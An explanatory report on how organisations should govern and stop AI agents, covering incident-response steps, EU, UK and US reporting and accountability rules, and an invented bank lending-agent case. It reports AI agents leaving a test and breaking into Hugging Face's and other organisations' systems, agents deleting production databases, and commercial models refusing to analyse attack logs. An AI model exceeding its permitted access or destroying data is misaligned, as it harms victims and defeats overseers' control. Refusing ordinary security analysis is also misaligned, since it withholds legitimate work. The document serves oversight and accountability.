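1. Detect the problem. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.
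2. Contain it. The person with stop authority halts the agent, and the security team withdraws its access. If staff don't know which agents are involved, they have to stop a whole group of them, as OpenAI did on 20 July.
3. Preserve evidence. Staff copy logs, memory and storage before rebuilding anything. OpenAI's rebuild in July cleared the agents' messages from the service, but the company had saved the old storage first.
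4. Notify those affected. More victims may turn up later. By 28 July OpenAI had found that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and it said it was notifying the owners directly.
5. Investigate the cause. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack logs with commercial AI models, which refused because the logs contained attack commands. It switched to a model on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours.
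6. Repair the cause. Closing the last weakness the agent used may leave others open, as OpenAI found in July.
7. Restart. The person with restart authority should see the earlier warnings as well as the latest repair, and someone should have tried to defeat the repair beforehand.

In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot emphasises the second step. He wants companies to be able to revoke one agent's access without halting the rest of the business, and argues that an emergency shutdown would not have prevented two other incidents this year. His advice suits a company that knows exactly what each agent can access. The Hugging Face case fits his argument against shutdowns less well, because OpenAI's responders had an alert two weeks before the attack and might have prevented it by stopping the test then.

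The fifth step can fail if investigators overlook some records. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the OpenAI incident with similar ones at Anthropic and Google. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and reported three incidents in July. The review had left out some sessions and so missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. An incident lead should record which logs the investigators searched so that internal audit can look for gaps.

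Raftari's single-author preprint from September 2026 proposes four roles for tests of powerful agents. A program owner at the provider is accountable for the test, and an environment owner at the organisation running the test is responsible for the systems it runs on. A security lead checks the containment and has the authority to stop the test, and an incident lead coordinates the response. A small team can give one person several roles as long as everyone knows who has which duty.

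In a company that deploys agents, Raftari's program owner is roughly the agent owner, and the environment owner is roughly the IT team that runs the platform. The other two roles stay almost the same. Raftari also wants the person commanding the response to be able to pause related tests in other teams. At OpenAI, someone with that power and a full list of earlier warnings could have kept the tests off after 5 July.

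Raftari's proposal has two gaps. It requires the "responsible team" to test the correction before approving a restart, but does not specify which of the four roles can give that approval. If the program owner decides by default, the person who most wants the results will judge whether the test is safe. The four roles also do not include compliance staff, although someone has to work out which authorities the company must inform. An incident lead who is busy containing an agent is unlikely to do that well alone.

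The design has not been tested yet. Raftari hypothesizes that agreeing on stop thresholds in advance shortens the time from detection to containment, and proposes experiments to check this. The events of 27 June support the hypothesis, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many harmless tests such thresholds would interrupt.

### Notification deadlines

Several laws may require a company to report an incident quickly. The table covers the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for financial firms, and the US rules on what companies must disclose to investors. The EU AI Act separately requires serious incidents to be reported.

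| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that decides how and why it uses the personal data (the controller), to the data protection authority | The controller becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, it must also tell them without undue delay |
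| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors, to a national cybersecurity authority or response team | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report one month after the fuller notice |
| DORA, Article 19 and its technical standards | Financial firms, to their supervisor | The firm classifies an incident as major; a second clock starts when it becomes aware of the incident | First notice within 4 hours of classification and normally within 24 hours of awareness. Next report within 72 hours of the first notice, final report a month after that |
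| US securities rules, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Most US companies with publicly traded shares, in a public filing with the SEC | The company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days. The company must decide without unreasonable delay after discovery |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and limiting it to breaches with a high risk to people. A compliance officer should check which rules apply.

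The deadlines can fall days apart. Suppose a company becomes aware of an incident at noon on a Sunday and decides the same day that it is material. Its early warning under NIS2 is due by noon on Monday, its GDPR notice by noon on Wednesday and its US filing by the end of Thursday. A bank that classifies the incident as major at 14:00 that Sunday must send its first DORA notice by 18:00 the same day.

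The start of each of these reporting periods depends on someone's judgement, so it can be disputed. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. An unexplained alert would not usually meet that test, but a company can't put off investigating the alert to delay the start of the period. If the service OpenAI took offline on 5 July had held customers' personal data, a 72-hour period would arguably have started that day, when responders confirmed the compromise. It would have ended on 8 July, well before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing.

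### Why one action may trigger several duties or none

Each of the four rules covers only certain companies and applies according to what an AI agent's action did to data, systems or investors, whether or not the agent had permission.

Suppose an agent at a European bank with shares listed in New York corrupts customer records and blocks payments for a day. The bank may have to report a data breach under the GDPR, a major incident under DORA and a material incident to the SEC. It would normally report under DORA instead of NIS2, because the EU treats DORA as the more specific law for financial firms. The lack of an attacker makes little difference, because the GDPR covers accidental loss and alteration of data, and the SEC explained when it adopted its rule that accidental events can count as cybersecurity incidents.

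The PocketOS deletion might have triggered a duty to report even though nobody stole anything, because losing access to personal data can itself be a breach under the GDPR. If the GDPR had applied to the car rental bookings, PocketOS would probably have been a processor, a company that handles data for others. It would have had to tell the rental firms without undue delay, and each firm would then have had to decide whether to notify an authority.

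The invented invoice agent would probably trigger none of the four. The altered record held a company's bank details, which are not usually personal data, and the loss from the four payments to a false account was too small to matter to investors or disrupt an important service. The manufacturer's contracts may still require it to notify its bank and its insurer promptly, which a compliance officer who checked only the table would miss.

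Notification rules work least well when an agent enters another organisation's systems, because the duty to notify generally falls on the organisation that holds the data. According to a passage posted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets connected with the tests. The customer records they read were limited to technical data about searches. Hugging Face would have had to decide whether the GDPR required a notice, which would depend on whether that data could identify anyone and put them at risk. The US rule concerns harm to a company's own systems and information, so a break-in elsewhere might not count as an incident for the company whose agent did it.

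The agent's operator may therefore know about the break-in but have no clear duty to report it, while the victim has that duty but doesn't know about the break-in. In such cases the operator decides what becomes public, based on its own assessment. Raftari notes that after Google's Gemini model accessed three organisations' systems during a test in May, Google reportedly did not disclose this publicly at first because it believed the organisations had suffered no damage. Google did say that the organisations were notified. They could judge the damage better than Google could.

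Fear of liability may discourage an operator from reporting an incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that after OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Much of that law requires intentional or knowing conduct, which would be hard to prove if no employee wanted the agents to leave the test.

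A company can reduce this conflict by committing in advance to promptly tell any organisation whose systems its agent has entered, even if no law requires it. The policy should name who sends the notice and set a deadline that starts when the company discovers the entry. Lawyers should review the wording, but if they can also delay the notice indefinitely, the victim may have to wait until the company has prepared its defence.

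## Named managers who answer for AI agents in banks

OpenAI did not name anyone who ordered a stop after its agents broke into Hugging Face, or who approved the restart a few days before the break-in. A British bank would find it harder to leave such people unnamed, because UK law requires banks to make named senior managers responsible for their activities. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to control those activities. In the United States, the firm bears most of the duty. Banks in both countries buy much of their AI from vendors, so the manager who answers for an agent may lack the power to stop it.

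### The Senior Managers Regime

The regime took effect for British banks in March 2016. Three years earlier, a parliamentary commission had concluded that top bankers escaped blame for failures by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime now covers most firms that the FCA regulates.

According to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board, a firm allocates responsibility for each key area to a senior manager, applies for FCA approval and records the manager's duties in a Statement of Responsibilities. The manager must then take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in that area.

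To penalise a manager under this test, a regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule and that the manager was responsible for the activity. It also has to show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position to avoid the breach "occurring (or continuing)". The words "or continuing", from the Financial Services and Markets Act, matter most for stopping an agent, because a manager who could not have foreseen a fault may still be liable for leaving the agent on after staff reported it.

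What counts as reasonable depends on what the manager knew or should have known, how quickly they acted, and whether they delegated to a suitable person and kept checking that person's work. A head of lending isn't liable simply because an agent made bad loans. Evidence in the manager's defence might include the agent's test results, a record of who is allowed to halt it and the date someone last practised halting it.

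The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, can publicly censure a senior manager, fine them without limit, suspend or restrict their approval, or ban them from working in regulated finance. A separate criminal offence carries up to seven years in prison. It applies only when a senior manager's decision causes a bank to fail, the manager knew of that risk, and their conduct fell far below the expected standard, so it wouldn't cover an agent's ordinary errors.

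In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB Bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 under the regime because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised a technology supplier adequately. The supplier, a sister company of TSB, had built a new computer platform for the bank and relied on subcontractors of its own. When TSB moved its customers to the platform in April 2018, many could not use their accounts. Abarca had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB checked them properly. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that an AI agent is safe takes a similar risk.

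The fine came five years after the failure, so the regime can't be relied on to stop anything by itself. It works through the precautions managers take because they might have to defend themselves later. Mills argues that personal accountability could matter in a technological arms race, when firms may treat fines as a cost of growth. A firm could easily treat a fine as small as Knight Capital's that way, but a manager can't pass a personal ban on to shareholders.

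### Accountability as agents gain autonomy

Mills, an executive director of the FCA, drew on 140 written submissions for his review. He sorts uses of AI into five levels according to what people still do, and judges how well the Senior Managers Regime works at each. The table adds an invented lending example for each level.

| Level and human role | Example in lending | Mills's judgement of the regime |
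|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator: uses AI as a tool | An underwriter asks AI to summarise bank statements | Works effectively |
| 2. Collaborator: works together with AI | The underwriter and the AI draft an assessment | Works effectively |
| 3. Consultant: decides after AI recommends | The AI recommends a loan and the underwriter decides | Works effectively, though people may need to challenge the AI's output |
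| 4. Approver: authorises what AI has prepared | The AI prepares the offer and payment, and the underwriter authorises them | Accountability stays clear, but oversight gets harder |
| 5. Observer: monitors AI that acts within set limits | The agent approves and pays loans up to a limit, and the underwriter watches the results | Accountability stays clear but is harder to exercise, and control is hard to prove |

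At the fifth level, Mills thinks the regulator may not be able to find anyone who was in practice responsible for what an AI system did. Opaque models contribute to this problem, as does model drift, the gradual change in how well a model performs as conditions change. The bank's documents would still name a manager, but that manager might not be able to show that anyone had meaningful control.

He thinks the gap could narrow because future models may be less opaque, and because better tools for checking systems before and after launch could help managers take reasonable steps, including with models that a third party runs. Neither development would help a manager who has to decide today whether to let an agent pay out loans.

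The FCA published the review on 6 July 2026. Its web page, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (FCA, 2026), lists seven recommendations, the third of which concerns accountability. Mills wants the FCA to track how far firms move towards the fourth and fifth levels and to clarify how managers can show that they took reasonable steps. He also wants firms to have controls that detect when a system leaves its expected bounds, and governance processes for responding. The recommendation doesn't specify who in the firm should be able to halt the system.

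Most banks may not have reached the difficult levels yet. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a Bank of England and FCA survey, published on 26 October, in which 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents. Most of those agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The results cover only the firms that took part, but they suggest the regime's good record with AI so far comes mainly from the levels at which Mills expected few problems.

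### The guidance Parliament asked for

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about the AI in their areas. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA responded in March by committing to share examples of good and poor practice.

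The promised publication, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), appeared on time on 19 October with 20 short case studies. It is less clear whether it delivered what the committee wanted. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the document creates no new regulatory expectations and leaves firms to judge what is proportionate.

National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes it as good practice for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and to seek information and expertise where they need it. This mostly restates the legal test. A head of lending would still not know how many test cases are enough, or how often to check a vendor's work. But a fixed number would go out of date quickly, and some managers would stop checking once they reached it.

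The examples of poor practice are more useful to someone who has to get an AI agent stopped. Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that the FCA expects firms to have escalation triggers and fallback options, and to understand their reliance on suppliers, including any reliance on a single model.

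A named manager needs to hear about failures, including those that did no harm. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in a speech that incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A bank that catches an agent just before it pays out bad loans may therefore still have to report it.

### Supervision rules for US brokers

American law has no close equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime. Federal bank regulators can fine or ban individual bankers, but a ban generally requires proof of dishonesty or of wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. Banks also don't have to tell regulators in advance which person is responsible for each area, so after a failure investigators may first have to work out who was in charge.

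The rules for securities brokers are closer to the British approach. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, released in December 2025, it warns that AI agents may act without a person's approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them and mishandle sensitive data. Their multi-step reasoning can also be hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider where a person should be in the loop, how to monitor an agent's access and record its actions, and how to limit what it can do. The report creates no new duties.

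The binding duty comes from FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. The firm must appoint a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, for each type of business that requires registration as a broker, and must assign every registered employee to a supervisor. An AI agent isn't a registered employee, so the rule doesn't directly require the firm to assign it a supervisor. But if the agent handles customers' trades, the firm has already named a principal for that business, who would have difficulty arguing that someone else was responsible for the agent's work.

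Another rule, 3130, requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review and test its compliance procedures. Like the statement that Knight Capital's chief executive signed, this certificate covers only processes, so it can be accurate even if the firm has no working way to stop a particular agent.

FINRA also explained in 2022 that a chief compliance officer's liability for poor supervision under Rule 3110 depends on whether the firm has given the officer supervisory duties, not on the job title alone. A broker that gives its compliance officer authority to stop an agent should write down whether the officer also supervises the agent's daily work. Otherwise, a capable officer may refuse the authority for fear of liability.

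### What governs agents in US banks

FINRA's rules don't cover a bank's ordinary lending. US banks managed the risks of lending models under guidance from 2011, which called for independent testing and continued monitoring after launch. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. Duffus and May (2026) report in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that the new guidance is non-binding and leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast. The regulators have promised only to ask banks for information about how they use AI.

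The exclusion could leave part of a lending process outside the guidance. If an agent collects an applicant's documents and then calls a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance presumably still covers the model but not the agent. A bank that tested only the model could fail to notice that the agent was passing the model the wrong income.

Banks' use of agents is regulated even though the guidance leaves agents out. According to Duffus and May, regulators expect banks to apply their own risk management and governance to whatever the guidance omits. Banks must operate safely and soundly, and regulators hold them responsible for work they hand to vendors. Lending law applies no matter what software makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids several kinds of discrimination and entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons for the refusal. If an agent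 can't supply accurate reasons, the bank has a legal problem even if every refusal was correct.

Duffus and May point banks to two voluntary frameworks, one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one for financial services that the Treasury Department developed with the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body. The frameworks can help a bank organise its work, but they don't give anyone in the bank the right to switch off a vendor's agent.

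### How ready US banks say they are

Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and advice to banks. They cite a company survey of 230 US banking professionals. About 72% named either regulatory reporting of AI failures or kill-switch protocols as the area where they felt least prepared.

The figure combines two answers, so it doesn't show how many people were worried about kill switches. At least one of the two answers must have drawn 36% or more, but Duffus and May don't say which. "Least prepared" is also a relative judgement, since even a well-prepared bank has a weakest area. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, but the article doesn't explain how the company chose them or what positions they held.

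Wolters Kluwer also benefits if banks feel unprepared. Duffus advises banks on AI governance, and May designs one of the company's compliance products. This is a reason to treat the 72% figure with caution. It doesn't undermine their advice to name an owner, agree on what triggers a stop and test that the stop works, because a bank can do all of this without buying anything.

The respondents ranked debt collection as the area where AI was most likely to harm customers, about ten points ahead of credit and underwriting. People who owe money are often in distress when the AI contacts them, and Duffus and May say these customers receive the least disclosure and protection.

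### A vendor's lending agent

In this invented case, a British bank uses a vendor's agent for personal loans, and the agent runs on the vendor's platform. It reads applicants' documents, estimates their income, approves or refuses each loan and instructs the bank's payment system to send the money. The bank receives 600 applications a day, about 90 of them from self-employed people.

On a Tuesday night the vendor updates the model without telling the bank. The agent starts counting some self-employed applicants' business turnover as personal income. An underwriter notices during a routine check on Friday at 9:00. By then, the agent has approved 120 of the 180 self-employed applications it received on Wednesday and Thursday. The loans average £8,000 each. The bank has paid out 70 of them, a total of £560,000, and will pay the other 50, another £400,000, that afternoon. Nobody knows yet how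 many of the borrowers can afford to repay.

Several people can stop part of the process.

| Who | What they can stop on Friday morning | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter | Nothing, unless the bank has given underwriters stop authority | Has to find someone who can act |
| Payments team | The 50 payments due that afternoon | The agent keeps making decisions |
| Lending operations | New applications before they reach the agent | The agent finishes those it already has |
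| Security team | The agent's access to the bank's systems | The agent can still email applicants from the vendor's platform |
| Vendor | The agent itself, or the faulty version of the model | The bank must still deal with the loans it has paid |

The bank should hold the payments first, because this protects £400,000 and takes only one team. It has promised the money to those 50 applicants, so its lawyers need to check how long it may delay payment while underwriters review the files. The head of retail lending, the senior manager responsible, should be able to order all the bank's steps with one decision, much as ESMA expects of a trading firm. The underwriter should be able to trigger the hold on payments without waiting for that decision.

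### What the contract must grant

Duffus and May argue that a named owner inside the bank has no real authority if the vendor's contract never granted it. That goes a little too far for payments, because the bank controls its own payment system and can refuse to send money whatever the contract says. The claim is closer to true in debt collection, where a vendor's agent may phone or write to customers from the vendor's own systems. The bank could stop sending new customer data, but the agent would still have the data it had already received.

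Duffus and May recommend that contracts require prompt notice of incidents and model changes, visibility into the model and its data, and a duty to flag complaints that suggest a fault in the AI. To prevent the first bad approvals in the lending case, the bank would have needed notice of Tuesday's update early enough to test the new version on old applications. With notice on Wednesday morning, it would only have known where to look for the problem.

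The bank would need several further terms:

- the right to suspend the agent, or any one of its tasks, without the vendor's consent
- a vendor contact with stop authority who answers at night and at weekends
- access to the previous version of the model for a set period after each update
- copies of the agent's logs, including after a suspension
- no minimum fee or penalty while the agent is suspended for a suspected fault

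The last item matters because a manager who has to pay for 600 decisions a day whether or not the agent runs has a reason to wait for more evidence.

Small banks may not get all these terms, because a vendor with hundreds of customers won't readily keep an old model running for one of them. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that firms told the FCA they find it hard to assess whether suppliers' AI fits their own risk frameworks. The FCA spoke to about 140 firms during 2025. Even so, firms can't outsource responsibility to technology vendors, according to the summary of the FCA's position in Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). A bank that can't get the right to suspend an agent should give it less to do, such as recommending loans but not paying them out.

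### Keeping the loans going

Stopping the agent leaves 600 applications a day for someone else to handle. Duffus and May write that a kill switch is useless in practice if managers won't disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it. They list four kinds of fallback: manual processing, fallback rules, a service with fewer functions and an alternative system.

Suppose the bank receives 600 applications a day and has 12 trained underwriters who each need half an hour per application. They can decide 168 in a seven-hour day, so the backlog grows by 432 a day. If the bank can use simple fixed rules to decide 300 straightforward applications a day, such as those from salaried customers whose wages are paid into an account at the bank, the underwriters have 300 left and the backlog grows by 132 a day. The bank could prevent most of that growth by temporarily taking applications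 only from existing customers.

The 180 decisions from Wednesday and Thursday also need to be rechecked, which would take all 12 underwriters just over a day. A plan that counts only new applications will fall behind on its first day. The bank could find this out beforehand by running the fallback for one morning every few months, which would also keep the underwriters in practice.

An alternative system that runs on the same model as the vendor's agent may share the fault or fail at the same time. Mills warns that an outage at one model provider could affect all the firms that rely on it, and a bank can't fix that alone. UK rules already require banks to identify their important services and set the longest disruption that customers could tolerate. If a bank includes lending among those services, its fallback has to be working within that limit.

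### Who tells the regulator

The bank has to report the lending failure itself, because the FCA generally doesn't regulate the vendor. British firms must tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to be told, and senior managers have a similar personal duty. The compliance team would usually prepare the notice, and the head of retail lending would make sure it was sent. If they disagree, the compliance officer should still be able to send it, because the manager whose area failed has the most to lose from reporting.

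The bank's first notice to the regulator doesn't need a full explanation. On Friday, the bank could report that an agent had probably overestimated some borrowers' incomes, that 70 loans had gone out and that 50 more were on hold. If the bank waited for the vendor to confirm the cause, the vendor would in effect decide when the regulator found out.

A US bank's duty to report would be less certain. It must tell its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a sufficiently serious computer-security incident, but an agent that misreads income without any break-in or outage may not count as one. The bank would probably tell the regulator anyway, because few bankers would want an examiner to find the bad loans first.

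### Can one manager answer for the whole process?

The FCA's leaders support the present rules. Its chair, Ashley Alder, said in the FCA's announcement of the Mills Review that relying on the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, had been critical to keeping pace with AI. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October that the FCA wasn't seeking new powers over AI for now, according to Legal 500. Mills reports that no firm argued for changing the regime's model of accountability. But firms had already paid to comply with the regime and had little reason to ask for a stricter one.

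The main argument for the regime is that managers have always answered for work they couldn't personally inspect. A head of lending with 500 underwriters hires suitable people, sets limits, checks a sample of files rather than reading every one, and acts on warnings. They could supervise an AI agent in much the same way.

Critics reply that an agent's work crosses departments. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* observes that responsibility for AI systems, and access to the knowledge and data about them, is typically spread across technology, operations, compliance, risk and other functions. In the lending case, the head of lending sets credit policy, the chief operating officer may own the vendor contract, and the payments team reports to a third person. The comparison with 500 underwriters also has a weakness, because they wouldn't all start making the same mistake on the same night.

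The reasonable-steps test could make this worse. The head of lending may have checked the credit policy, the chief operating officer may have checked the contract and the head of payments may have checked the payment limits, all with reasonable care. If the fault arose because nobody compared the model update with the income rules, the bank may have broken a rule, but the regime would penalise none of the three named managers because each of them passed the test.

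Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* notes that the FCA has consulted on whether to require firms to make a single senior manager responsible for AI. Most respondents to the regulators' 2022 discussion of AI thought the existing structures were sufficient. A head of AI would have to answer for lending, fraud checks and debt collection, and would know less about each than the people who run them. Those people might also be less attentive once someone else was responsible.

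A better arrangement would make one senior manager responsible for each process that an agent runs, from application to payment, across all the departments involved. The regime already allows a bank to allocate responsibilities this way. According to Mondaq's article on the guidance, the FCA expects a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable. For the lending agent, the agent owner could handle daily oversight and the head of retail lending could be ultimately accountable.

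The other managers would keep their own duties, but they would have to agree beforehand that the head of lending can halt the payments and suspend the vendor's agent. They may resist, because a halt that suits lending could disrupt their work. If they won't agree, a sensible candidate for head of lending would refuse to sign the Statement of Responsibilities, because signing would mean taking the blame for a process that other people control.

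With that agreement in place, the present regime is probably adequate for agents that prepare loans for a person to approve, but less clearly so for agents that decide and pay on their own. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports a warning from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England that regulators must keep asking whether existing frameworks are sufficient as AI becomes more capable. In its submission to Mills, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body TheCityUK asked for clarity on how the regime applies where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. Some of its members wanted worked examples from the FCA, while others wanted clarification only for problems that firms could demonstrate. The FCA would satisfy both groups if it took a case like the lending agent's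 and explained which of the bank's managers should have stopped the agent and by when.

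## The EU AI Act's duty to appoint people who can intervene

The senior manager who answers for a bank's lending agent rarely watches it work. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to appoint people to oversee it. The system's provider must design it so that those people can stop it. These duties do not apply until December 2027, and most office agents will probably fall outside them.

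### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. It regulates "AI systems", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent meets every part of that definition. However, most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent can be an AI system without being high-risk (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

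An AI system is high-risk under the Act in two cases. The first is when it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. The second is when its provider intends it for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

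Nannini and colleagues classify common agents by what they do. Agents that screen CVs or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, while those that process invoices, write code or look for sales leads generally are not. On that reading, the agents that deleted the databases at SaaStr and PocketOS would have fallen outside the high-risk rules, as would the invented invoice agent. Annex III classifies AI systems mostly by whose rights they may affect, but the damage in those cases depended on what the agent had permission to delete or pay.

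Whether an AI system is high-risk usually depends on the purpose its provider intends. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, supervisors will look for that purpose in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The article summarises the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that under the draft a system stays high-risk even if a person reviews its results. Several linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by having one agent read CVs, another score them and a third write the rejections.

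A company can also become a provider without selling anything. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. A human resources team could do this in an afternoon with a general-purpose AI tool. The company would then have a provider's duties, which include technical documentation, a conformity assessment and registration in an EU database.

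For an ordinary office agent, the Act's closest equivalent is Article 4, on AI literacy. Since an amendment in July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 4 doesn't require them to give anyone the authority to stop an agent.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates cover Article 14, on the design of human oversight, and Article 26, on deployers. Article 73, on serious incidents, was not postponed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define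 them were postponed, so it will probably have little effect before the new dates.

Systems already on the market get a longer exemption. If a provider lawfully sells a recruitment agent for the first time in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to that type of agent only once its design changes significantly. A company that buys the same agent in 2029 could therefore have no duty under the Act to appoint an overseer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

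Few agents stay unchanged for long. Replacing the underlying language model looks like a significant change, but a series of small updates is harder to judge. ESMA has warned about the same problem with trading algorithms. A company that relies on the exemption should record every update, or it won't be able to show that the design is still the same.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

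- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state"

The provider may build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For some systems that identify people by their biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

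Article 14 goes further than RTS 6, the EU's trading rules, in that the appointed overseers should be able to interrupt the system themselves. Under RTS 6, it is enough for a compliance officer to be able to telephone someone with access to the kill switch.

The Act doesn't define a safe state, which is a problem when an agent stops halfway through a task. If a recruitment agent stops after booking an interview but before inviting the candidate, a manager will wait for someone who doesn't know about the appointment. The provider therefore has to work out what would be left unfinished if the agent stopped at each stage, and tell the deployer how to complete or cancel it.

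### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with the support they need. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

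Article 26 does not specify what the authority must cover. Read with Article 14, that authority should at least include overriding the system's output and pressing the stop button without first asking permission. The deployer can choose the person's rank and department, and Article 26 sets no rule on who covers for them at night or on holiday.

Article 26 requires the deployer, as an organisation, to suspend use of the system when it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. This standard is lower than proof, which suits an overseer who has seen a suspicious pattern but can't yet explain it. The deployer must also inform, without undue delay, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The article does not specify who may end the suspension.

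| Situation | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Build in the means of oversight and specify any the deployer must add | Appoint, train and support overseers; an employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives |
| Normal use | Collect and review information on how the system performs | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs |
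| Signs of a risk | Investigate and correct the system | Suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority |
| Serious incident | Report to the authority, investigate and take corrective action | Immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |

A company that breaches its duties as a deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for smaller companies the lower of the two limits applies. The Act's fines apply to organisations as providers or deployers, and an employee who oversees a system is neither.

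### Credit for financial firms

Under Article 26, a financial institution that complies with the governance rules in EU financial law counts as having met the duty to monitor a high-risk system. It keeps the system's logs with the other records that financial law requires.

The credit covers the "monitoring obligation" and does not mention the duty to appoint overseers, so a bank still has to name competent people with authority over its lending agent. It is less clear whether the credit also covers the duties to inform the authority and suspend the system, because they are in the same subparagraph as the duty to monitor. The safer reading is that a bank still has both duties.

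Banking rules and the AI Act also address different harms. A risk department mainly checks whether borrowers will repay. If a lending agent wrongly refuses many reliable applicants from one ethnic group, the bank's default rate stays low and its usual risk reports show nothing wrong. A bank that relies on existing governance should therefore add a check on whom the agent refuses.

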